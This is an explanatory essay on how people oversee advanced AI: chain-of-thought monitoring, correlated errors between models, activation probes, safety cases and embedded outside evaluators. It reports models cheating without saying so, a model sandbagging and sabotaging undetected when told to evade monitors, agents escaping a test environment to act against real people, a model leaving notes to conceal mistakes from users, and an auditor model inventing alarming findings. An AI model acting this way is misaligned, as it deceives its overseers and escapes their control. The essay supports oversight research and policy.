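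But the system under review writes the text. In AISI's experiments, the models often wrote no reasoning about their cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model questioned in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. Incriminating text is therefore strong evidence of cheating, but innocent text or silence is only weak evidence that the system did not cheat.

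Access to a model's reasoning text also depends on the model's maker. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of its analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

For a time, the evidence on how well models can be monitored was fairly encouraging. OpenAI found that models that think longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that asking follow-up questions helps. It also found that a smaller model reasoning at length can match a larger one reasoning briefly while being easier to monitor, though it needs more computing power. Training at the scale used then did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. In a later post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI treated the models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring.

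OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors, Astra deliberately underperformed in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI's more detailed system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

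OpenAI points out that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also says Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

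A drop in flags is hard to interpret when monitorability has also fallen. Suppose two models each misbehave 100 times, and a monitor catches 80 of the older model's cases but only 40 of the newer one's. The newer model gets half as many flags even though it behaves no better. This may not be what happened with Astra, since OpenAI has other evidence on its alignment and its monitors examine actions as well as reasoning. To rule it out, someone would have to run the monitor on known cases of the model's misbehaviour.

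On 9 September, OpenAI added a caveat to its already published *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It also clarified that its measure of how often Astra reasons about being graded or monitored counts only cases where the model puts this reasoning into words.

Future models could be designed in ways that leave less of their reasoning to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that can repeat part of its internal computation before producing the next piece of text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting.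 TNW (2026) notes that people on both sides had signed a July 2025 paper by around forty researchers that called chain-of-thought monitoring a fragile opportunity.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

During training, automated graders score a model's work, and the training strengthens behaviour that scores well. If the graders could read the model's reasoning, the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well regardless of what it then does, much as the installation assistant learned to hide its errors.

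The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI published in late September, under which automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The drawback is that developers who see a bad intention in the reasoning cannot simply train the model to stop expressing it, because that might remove the evidence and leave the behaviour.

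OpenAI accidentally broke this rule when graders scored reasoning text during some of the training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's account. OpenAI presented evidence that the grading had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Outsiders who read a model's chain of thought therefore also need to know how the company trained the model, and they can usually learn this only from the company.

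OpenAI's guidelines also recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them afterwards. Investigators could then be confident that they had what the model originally wrote, but this would not make the reasoning more complete or honest.

### How often two models make the same mistake

A second model can read far more than a person can, and it may not share the goals of the model it monitors. OpenAI uses a reasoning model to review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and the results arrive around 30 minutes later. Whether such a check gives the overseer independent information depends largely on whether the two models miss the same problems.

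Researchers often use multiple-choice questions to measure whether models make the same mistakes. Two good models will agree most of the time because both are right, so the useful cases are the ones where both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would choose the same one a third of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. An overseer who picks the two best models on the market, from rival companies, may therefore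 get less independence than she expects.

Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for accuracy. In simplified form it is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected figure is how often two models with those accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose each model is right on 80% of questions with four options. Both would be right on 64% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, the measure is 0.42, where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means complete agreement. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

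Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that they also found errors become more correlated as models become more capable. It also cites work by Panickssery and colleagues in which models recognised and favoured their own writing. A monitor from the same family as the model it watches may therefore be lenient towards it and miss some of the same faults.

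Answering exam questions is quite different from watching an agent, and two models that give the same wrong answer in chemistry might still notice different kinds of misconduct. Evidence from software is somewhat closer to monitoring. According to Ghanem, two preprints from 2026 repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents instead of human programmers, and the agents' programs often failed together. Ghanem hypothesizes that models that build, defend and attack the same software share failures across all three jobs, but nobody has yet measured this directly.

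Research that uses a second model as a check faces the same doubt. *The Law of Stop* used two language models from different laboratories to independently classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm under rules fixed in advance. This is better than relying on one model, but given the findings on correlated errors, the models' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated coders would be.

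### Measuring independence instead of assuming it

Ghanem argues that independence is a property of a pair of models, so the same checker may be independent of one model but not of another. Suppose one model writes programs, 20% of which contain a flaw, and a second model checks programs and misses 10% of flaws. If the two models' failures were unrelated, 2% of the programs would pass the check with a flaw.

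Some programs are harder than others, however. Suppose half are easy, and on those the builder makes a flaw 2% of the time and the checker misses 2% of flaws. On the hard half, the figures are 38% and 18%. The averages are still 20% and 10%, but now 3.4% of programs get through with a flaw. In general,

escape rate = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two rates rise and fall together. Models that learned from the same data may push it higher, because the patterns that lead one to write a flaw can lead the other to see nothing wrong.

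Ghanem proposes a test of whether a checker's failures are independent of the builder's. Someone plants flaws that did not come from the builder, then compares the share of these that the checker misses with the share it misses of the builder's own flaws. The *coincident-failure ratio* is the second share divided by the first, so a checker that misses 10% of the planted flaws and 30% of the builder's has a ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 means the two are independent, and a ratio below 1 means the checker is better at finding this builder's flaws than the planted ones.

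Underestimating a checker's miss rate by a factor of 3 can change the decision to stop. Suppose a builder makes a flaw 20% of the time and the checker raises no false alarms. An overseer who believes the checker misses 10% of flaws will put the chance of a flaw after a clean result at 2.4%. If the checker actually misses 30%, the true chance is 7%. If a flaw would do 20 times as much harm as a needless stop, she should stop the program whenever the chance of a flaw is above about 4.8%, but her estimate would lead her to let it run.

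Choosing a different vendor removes only some of what two models can have in common. Ghanem's list is longer:

| What the two models share | What can go wrong | How to look for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Both have the same idea of what normal code looks like | Ask developers to disclose the overlap |
| A common ancestor model | Their errors are nearly identical | Measure the coincident-failure ratio |
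| Developer and training procedure | The judge favours its own family's work | Hide who wrote the work |
| Tools, prompts and settings | One bad setting affects both | Audit the configuration |
| Method of checking | A checker that learned from examples misses what the builder misses | Measure the ratio for each type of fault |
| The standard they check against | Work that meets a mistaken requirement passes every check | Have the owner of the requirement review it |

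One difficulty with this proposal is that the planted faults must resemble the ones that matter. A ratio measured on common coding errors is weak evidence about a model that is trying to avoid detection. Still, measuring the ratio for some faults is better than inferring that two models are independent because different companies made them.

### Checks that do not rely on a model's judgment

Ghanem also recommends *deterministic* checks, which apply a fixed rule and always give the same result for the same input. Examples include a program that scans code for a known type of flaw and a gate that refuses any action a policy forbids. A mathematical proof that software meets its specification also avoids relying on a model's output. These methods do not share a language model's learned blind spots, but each covers only the faults its designers anticipated. All of them can pass software that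 meets a mistaken specification, so Ghanem leaves people to decide what the specification should require and to keep the power to halt the system as a last resort.

Simple measurements can help overseers detect misconduct by AI agents. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July 2026 its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test. The team investigated and found that some agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The transfers were visible regardless of what the agents had written about their work. A record of data transfers cannot show what an agent intended, but an overseer often needs to know only that something has crossed a boundary it should not have.

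There is also good evidence for using AI as a checker. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. Planting the flaws let the organisers measure the miss rate, which was about 14%. Few companies have a comparable figure for a monitor that watches for misconduct.

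A monitor's warning can also be correct but come too late. Help Net Security explains that the risk score for agent-written code may arrive after a person has approved the code and merged it into the company's software. When the company introduces a new model, the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old one until someone updates them. Meanwhile, the agents' code and tests accumulate, and both agents and reviewers use them to decide what is normal. If the agents consistently overlook a kind of problem, their tests can miss it too.

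### Measuring activity inside the model

As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers, called *activations*, which it uses to produce the next piece of text. Researchers can label activations from, for example, honest and dishonest answers, and use them to train a small program, called a *probe* or *activation classifier*, to tell the two apart.

A probe works even when the model writes no reasoning about an action, a problem AISI encountered with Opus 4.7. Like the drain-pipe thermometer at Three Mile Island, the probe does not depend on what the system reports about itself.

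OpenAI made probes the first layer of the monitoring it expanded after the July intrusion. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), these classifiers inspect the model's activity at every token, which is a word or part of a word, and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes later layers in which reviewer models examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene.

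When OpenAI replayed the records of the July intrusion through this system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point when the agents escaped their test environment. An incident in September was a better test because the designers had not seen it in advance. A model in training used a misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. All these times come from OpenAI.

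The layers are there partly because a classifier that checks every token has many chances to be wrong. If it raised a false alarm once in a million tokens, it would raise 1,000 for every billion tokens, far more than people could investigate. But layers that can each dismiss a warning also dismiss some real ones. If each of three layers forwards 90% of real problems, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 73% reach a person. Two checks that can each order a stop on their own miss fewer problems than either would alone, because a problem has to get past both.

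A more basic limit on probes is that people can label only the cases they understand, which also limits the reporter for the diamond in the vault. A high score shows only that the activity resembles activity people labeled dishonest, and the resemblance may have another cause. If a developer trained the model to score well on the probe, the probe could lose its value for the same reason that reasoning text does when graders read it.

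The model's maker has even more influence over a probe's results than the model does, because it holds the activations, chooses the examples, trains the probe and decides which scores count as alarming. A probe can give the company's staff evidence that does not depend on what the model says. But a regulator who receives only the company's summary of the scores is still relying on the company. To get independent evidence, the regulator would need someone with direct access to the model to make or repeat the measurement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let Goodfire, which specialises in this kind of analysis, study its models' internals.

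Coverage is also incomplete. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company monitors its most advanced models in "most" internal and external settings, including every internal use that involves tools.

### When a model writes the risk assessment

Companies have begun to ask for more formal arguments that a system is safe to run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that rewards a model for its results. The ideal is a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind used for aircraft and nuclear plants.

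A model could write an assessment of an AI system, and models already do part of the work behind such assessments. If the system under review wrote the assessment, the whole document would be a self-report, however many tests it cited. If another model from the same company wrote it, that model might share the faults it was supposed to find.

An assessor can also have incentives of its own. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model from Anthropic to investigate other models. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, or for identifying behaviour they had planted in the target. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established. Like the system that always says "safe", it was biased, but towards alarm.

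Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and by including harmless targets, which were necessary to keep false alarms low. When half of the training used harmless targets, the auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for quality. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, scored 68.0 for quality.

That is a real improvement, but it depended on Rosu and Wang knowing which targets had a planted fault, and nobody knows that about a new model. They also note that existing automated auditors largely fail against models that researchers deliberately made hard to audit. Many automated investigations are also unrealistic, and a model may detect that it is being tested, much as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory tests.

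A company could respond by demanding very strong evidence for any assessment that a model writes. If another model judges that evidence, the overseer must again ask whether the two models fail in the same cases. A person judging it needs the underlying records, enough time to read a fair sample of them, and some idea of how often the assessing model misses a planted fault. *The Law of Stop* separates the question of whose knowledge counts from that of what evidence justifies a stop, and proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to that evidence.

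Someone deciding whether to stop an AI system would do better to examine a sample of the records and write down their own conclusion before opening the model's assessment. When an agent submits code with its own explanation of what it did and why, reviewers tend to accept the stated intention, according to Help Net Security, and even sharp reviewers can do this. Ghanem makes the same point in statistical terms, arguing that a person's view is no longer independent of the machine's verdict if they see the verdict first.

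## Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

Outsiders who want to read an AI model's records must get them from the company that holds them. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. By the end of November, one team had begun work at Anthropic on roughly those terms, and OpenAI had signed narrower agreements with four organisations.

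### What the companies promised

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the proposal in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same commitment that day.

Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that embedded evaluators should be able to observe a model during training, follow decisions about building and deploying it, and talk directly to staff, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. An evaluator with that access in May could have asked OpenAI's engineers about the unauthorised traffic they had noticed, two months before OpenAI understood what it meant.

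Outsiders had already examined unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. The September promises went further because evaluators would stay inside the company and see how it works as well as what its models do.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

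Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters story, reports that the team has six people. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

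Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The team has no access to customer data or legally privileged material, and normally none to the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally share them after internal approval when the stakes are high enough. METR has to keep the team's work from its other researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

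METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what it had to remove.

These terms came out of a negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

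### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of each. Some of the assessors also published their own terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | One training run in the first phase |
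| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The work was only beginning when OpenAI announced it. Transluce's six-week pilot was due to start in early December. Apollo will send six people for four months but gave no start date, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI described both of METR's assessments as intentions, and the second was based on a preliminary agreement.

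thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised. One of the assessors agrees about its own case. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI's answer, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, is that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

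### Who chooses what the evaluators see

METR learned how incomplete its first transcripts of the July intrusion were only because it could check them against the agents' message board. Any evaluator who receives a selection of records needs a similar way to check whether it is complete.

The new agreements differ in how much the company decides. Within its one training run, METR can set its own priorities and decide what to search for. It can sample transcripts, the records of OpenAI's monitors, and versions of the model saved at different points in training. Apollo can use code, datasets, training results and saved versions of models, but only for the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. One claim is that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, and another is that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Even if Apollo examines every agreed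 claim well, it could miss a fault that none of them covers.

Access to training records can matter a great deal. According to UA.News, GPT-5.6 Sol began writing notes during training that instructed later versions of itself to conceal mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI published the finding itself. An evaluator who could test only the finished model might, with luck, have seen the hidden mistakes, but not the instructions to conceal them.

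Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This keeps readers from mistaking a narrow review for a complete one, though Transluce still won't have the missing records.

*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes METR's October view that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

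### Talking to staff

Some of the most useful knowledge in a company is never formally recorded, or does not reach the people who need it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were using a server as a message board, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not. An evaluator who could talk freely to both groups might have noticed the gap.

At OpenAI, Apollo may speak only to employees the company has selected, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it has not selected. But an employee with something damaging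 to report may not want the company to know that she is talking.

The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR proposed private interviews with staff. Anthropic's encouragement to share information is closer to this proposal than OpenAI's list is.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing anything OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in some other way. There is a reasonable case for this, since an offhand remark may be wrong. But a company will be less willing to confirm a remark that makes it look bad.

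However, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, and the refusal is itself evidence. Suppose Apollo wants to publish 100 statements by employees, 10 of which reveal a serious problem. OpenAI declines to confirm 8 of those 10, and also 18 of the 90 harmless ones, for ordinary reasons of confidentiality. The chance that a declined statement reveals a serious problem is then 8 in 26, or about 31%, compared with 10% for all 100 statements. This is far from proof, but it could justify a regulator's request to see the underlying records.

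### What evaluators may publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. If the evidence is removed, readers cannot check the conclusion and must decide how far to trust Apollo. That is still better than having to trust OpenAI, provided Apollo saw the evidence itself.

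Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, apart from redactions, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because the main model in the July intrusion was one that OpenAI had built for internal research. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee would be better informed than any regulator who had only the published version.

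Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and they leave readers with different things to take on trust:

| Level | Access | Publication | What readers take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it | That Anthropic asked the right question and did not block a bad answer |
| Second | More information | No approval, but redactions that the evaluator can challenge publicly | That Anthropic supplied the information that mattered |
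| Third | Close to an employee's | Much the same as the second | That nothing decisive lies in the excluded categories |

METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

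At the first level, a favourable report is weak evidence because the company could have blocked an unfavourable one. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic announced every investigation at the start, since readers would then notice if a report never appeared.

### Who pays the evaluator

Under Anthropic's standard, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting this standard. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on individuals, philanthropies and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. However, METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the July investigation. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides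 devices and desks.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in those clients trusting the models.

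Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI is even closer. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, which fits OpenAI's statement that the findings are mainly for its own researchers. Such work may well make the models safer, but it gives an outside overseer little information unless Goodfire publishes its findings.

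An evaluator can depend on a laboratory without taking its money or equity. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. METR's investigators acknowledged this pressure in August, although METR had taken no fee.

### The comparison with bank supervision

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to catch dangerous risk-taking early. The company concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

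Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the plan places evaluators inside the laboratories, as examiners are placed inside banks, but leaves out what makes bank examiners effective. A bank supervisor gets its money from the state or from a levy, so a bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with. The supervisor escalates in steps that the bank knows in advance, from a question to a warning to an order. Ultimately, it can freeze a product, block a dividend or require the bank to raise more capital.

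They propose the same for AI. All participating companies would pay into a fund, which an independent body would administer. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to its board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who does not report to the chief executive would hold the power to stop a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
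- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment.

Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI said in September 2024 that this committee could delay a model's release over safety concerns, so an outside evaluator can now reach people inside the company who can at least delay a release. The Environmental Protection Agency's testers and California's motor vehicle officials had no similar access at the companies they dealt with.

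But the terms Transluce has published set no deadline for a reply and do not oblige the committee to act. The escalation route is also too slow for an incident in progress. On 19 July, OpenAI's own staff took more than five hours after an alert to start stopping the runs. An assessor who had to go through a contact, then executives, then a board committee would probably have taken longer. The route suits decisions that are weeks away, such as a release or the next large training run.

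Powers can also go unused. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss regulator, which had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The authors do not think AI companies need to wait for a law before giving an outsider the power to stop certain actions. A company could grant that power by contract. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Regulation by statute came later. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop anything, and the terms published in November for OpenAI's assessors do not include such a power.

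### Should an evaluator be able to order a stop?

The companies say that evaluators should inform the decision but leave it to the people responsible. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify, but that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

A good argument for this division is that an evaluator's expertise is mostly in judging how likely a fault is, not in weighing its harm against the harm of a needless stop. She may also be too cautious, because people will blame her for a disaster she let through but not for the benefits lost to a needless stop. If a fault would do 10 times as much harm as a needless stop, an evaluator who gives the harm of a needless stop only a tenth of its real weight would stop the system when the probability of a fault reached about 1%, instead of 9%.

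The company's own judgment is likely to err the other way. If it would bear only half of the harm, and the public the other half, it would stop the system only when the chance of a fault was above one in six, or about 17%. If an honest evaluator reports a 12% chance and everyone believes her, the company will still keep the system running, although the public would be better off if it stopped. More information cannot fix this, so the evaluator would have to tell someone who counts the whole harm and has the power to stop the system.

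Publishing the finding puts some pressure on the company, but only after review and redaction are finished. Giving the evaluator the kind of narrow power that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, over a few listed actions, seems a reasonable compromise. It keeps the evaluator out of most decisions, and the company can contest the list of actions before it signs.

### Six people and a very large company

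Even with perfect terms, a small team can miss most of what happens. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Large banks, he says, get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure. He would still rather have the six than none. His firm sells security services, so it may gain from demand for more auditing, but the difference in staffing supports his point.

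Anthropic found four incidents among its 141,000 old transcripts. If each had left evidence in only one transcript, six evaluators who together read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have less than a 3% chance of seeing any of the four. Evaluators therefore have to search for particular signs, and what they find depends greatly on who designs the search.

They will also rely on AI to do much of the reading, as METR did in August. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together. The companies' own staff have the same problem, so employee-level access doesn't remove it.

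Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If two teams run the same test on the same model and get different results, neither result is a strong reason to stop the model.

Models may behave differently when they detect a test. Working inside the company helps evaluators with this old problem, because records of ordinary internal use show how models behaved when they had less reason to think they were being tested. Apollo's agreement covers internal use, which would be hard to examine only from outside.

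### Employees who speak up

Employees already have inside access, but they depend on the company for their pay, so reporting a problem is risky for them.

Before it announced the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the July intrusion. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to quietly walk back.

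OpenAI disputes that picture of the programme. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, says the company is giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. NPR's report does not give OpenAI's reason for the dismissals, so it does not show that the company was punishing anyone for working with outsiders. Whatever the reason, future evaluators lost someone who knew the company's systems and had helped their predecessors. Other employees may have become more careful about what they say.

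California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also let employees report anonymously and tell those who do, each month, what the company has done in response.

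The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer on another team who notices something strange. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who saw agents leaving each other messages in May would have struggled to argue that this was a danger on that scale. The act also does not include embedded evaluators among the people to whom she can safely report.

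Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a protection that would apply earlier. Before each important decision, the company would record who had challenged it and what they said. It would share the names with an outside supervisor but not the public, so a junior employee could object without being punished for it.

### From voluntary access to a duty

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, proposed a general scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period. Anyone relying on it has to trust that the company supplied accurate information and that little has changed since. The highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

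Transluce's six weeks are near the bottom on that scale. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is more continuous, but it depends on Anthropic's own computers and records, so it would not meet the highest standard against a company determined to deceive. The institute recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

So far, the companies have mostly decided for themselves how much assurance to give. OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic also signed. The Accord is voluntary and, according to the September 2026 Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. A company could comply with an auditor at any of Anthropic's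 three levels, although the lowest would give an outside overseer very little.

California legislators have proposed bills to build a profession of AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would require auditors to enroll with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers that obtained a certificate some protection from lawsuits. The UN's scientific panel lists a similar option, in which companies buy oversight from government-licensed private supervisors. Companies would still pay their supervisors, but a supervisor that was too lenient would risk losing its licence.

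Anthropic had supported transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315), but The Decoder reports that Amodei came to think they were no longer enough and called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those risks. Under his proposal, a government agency could use the results to block or withdraw a dangerous model.

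## What the laws on stopping AI accept as evidence

The government agency that Amodei proposed would need a rule about how much evidence is enough to block or withdraw a model, but few laws contain one. Most laws that require or allow a stop rely on information from the company that built or runs the system, and often the company also decides whether that information calls for a stop. By contrast, in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models on grounds it did not publish, so outsiders could not judge whether the order was justified.

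### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

*The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez, asks four questions about any power to stop a machine: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. The problem for the operators at Three Mile Island was the evidence.

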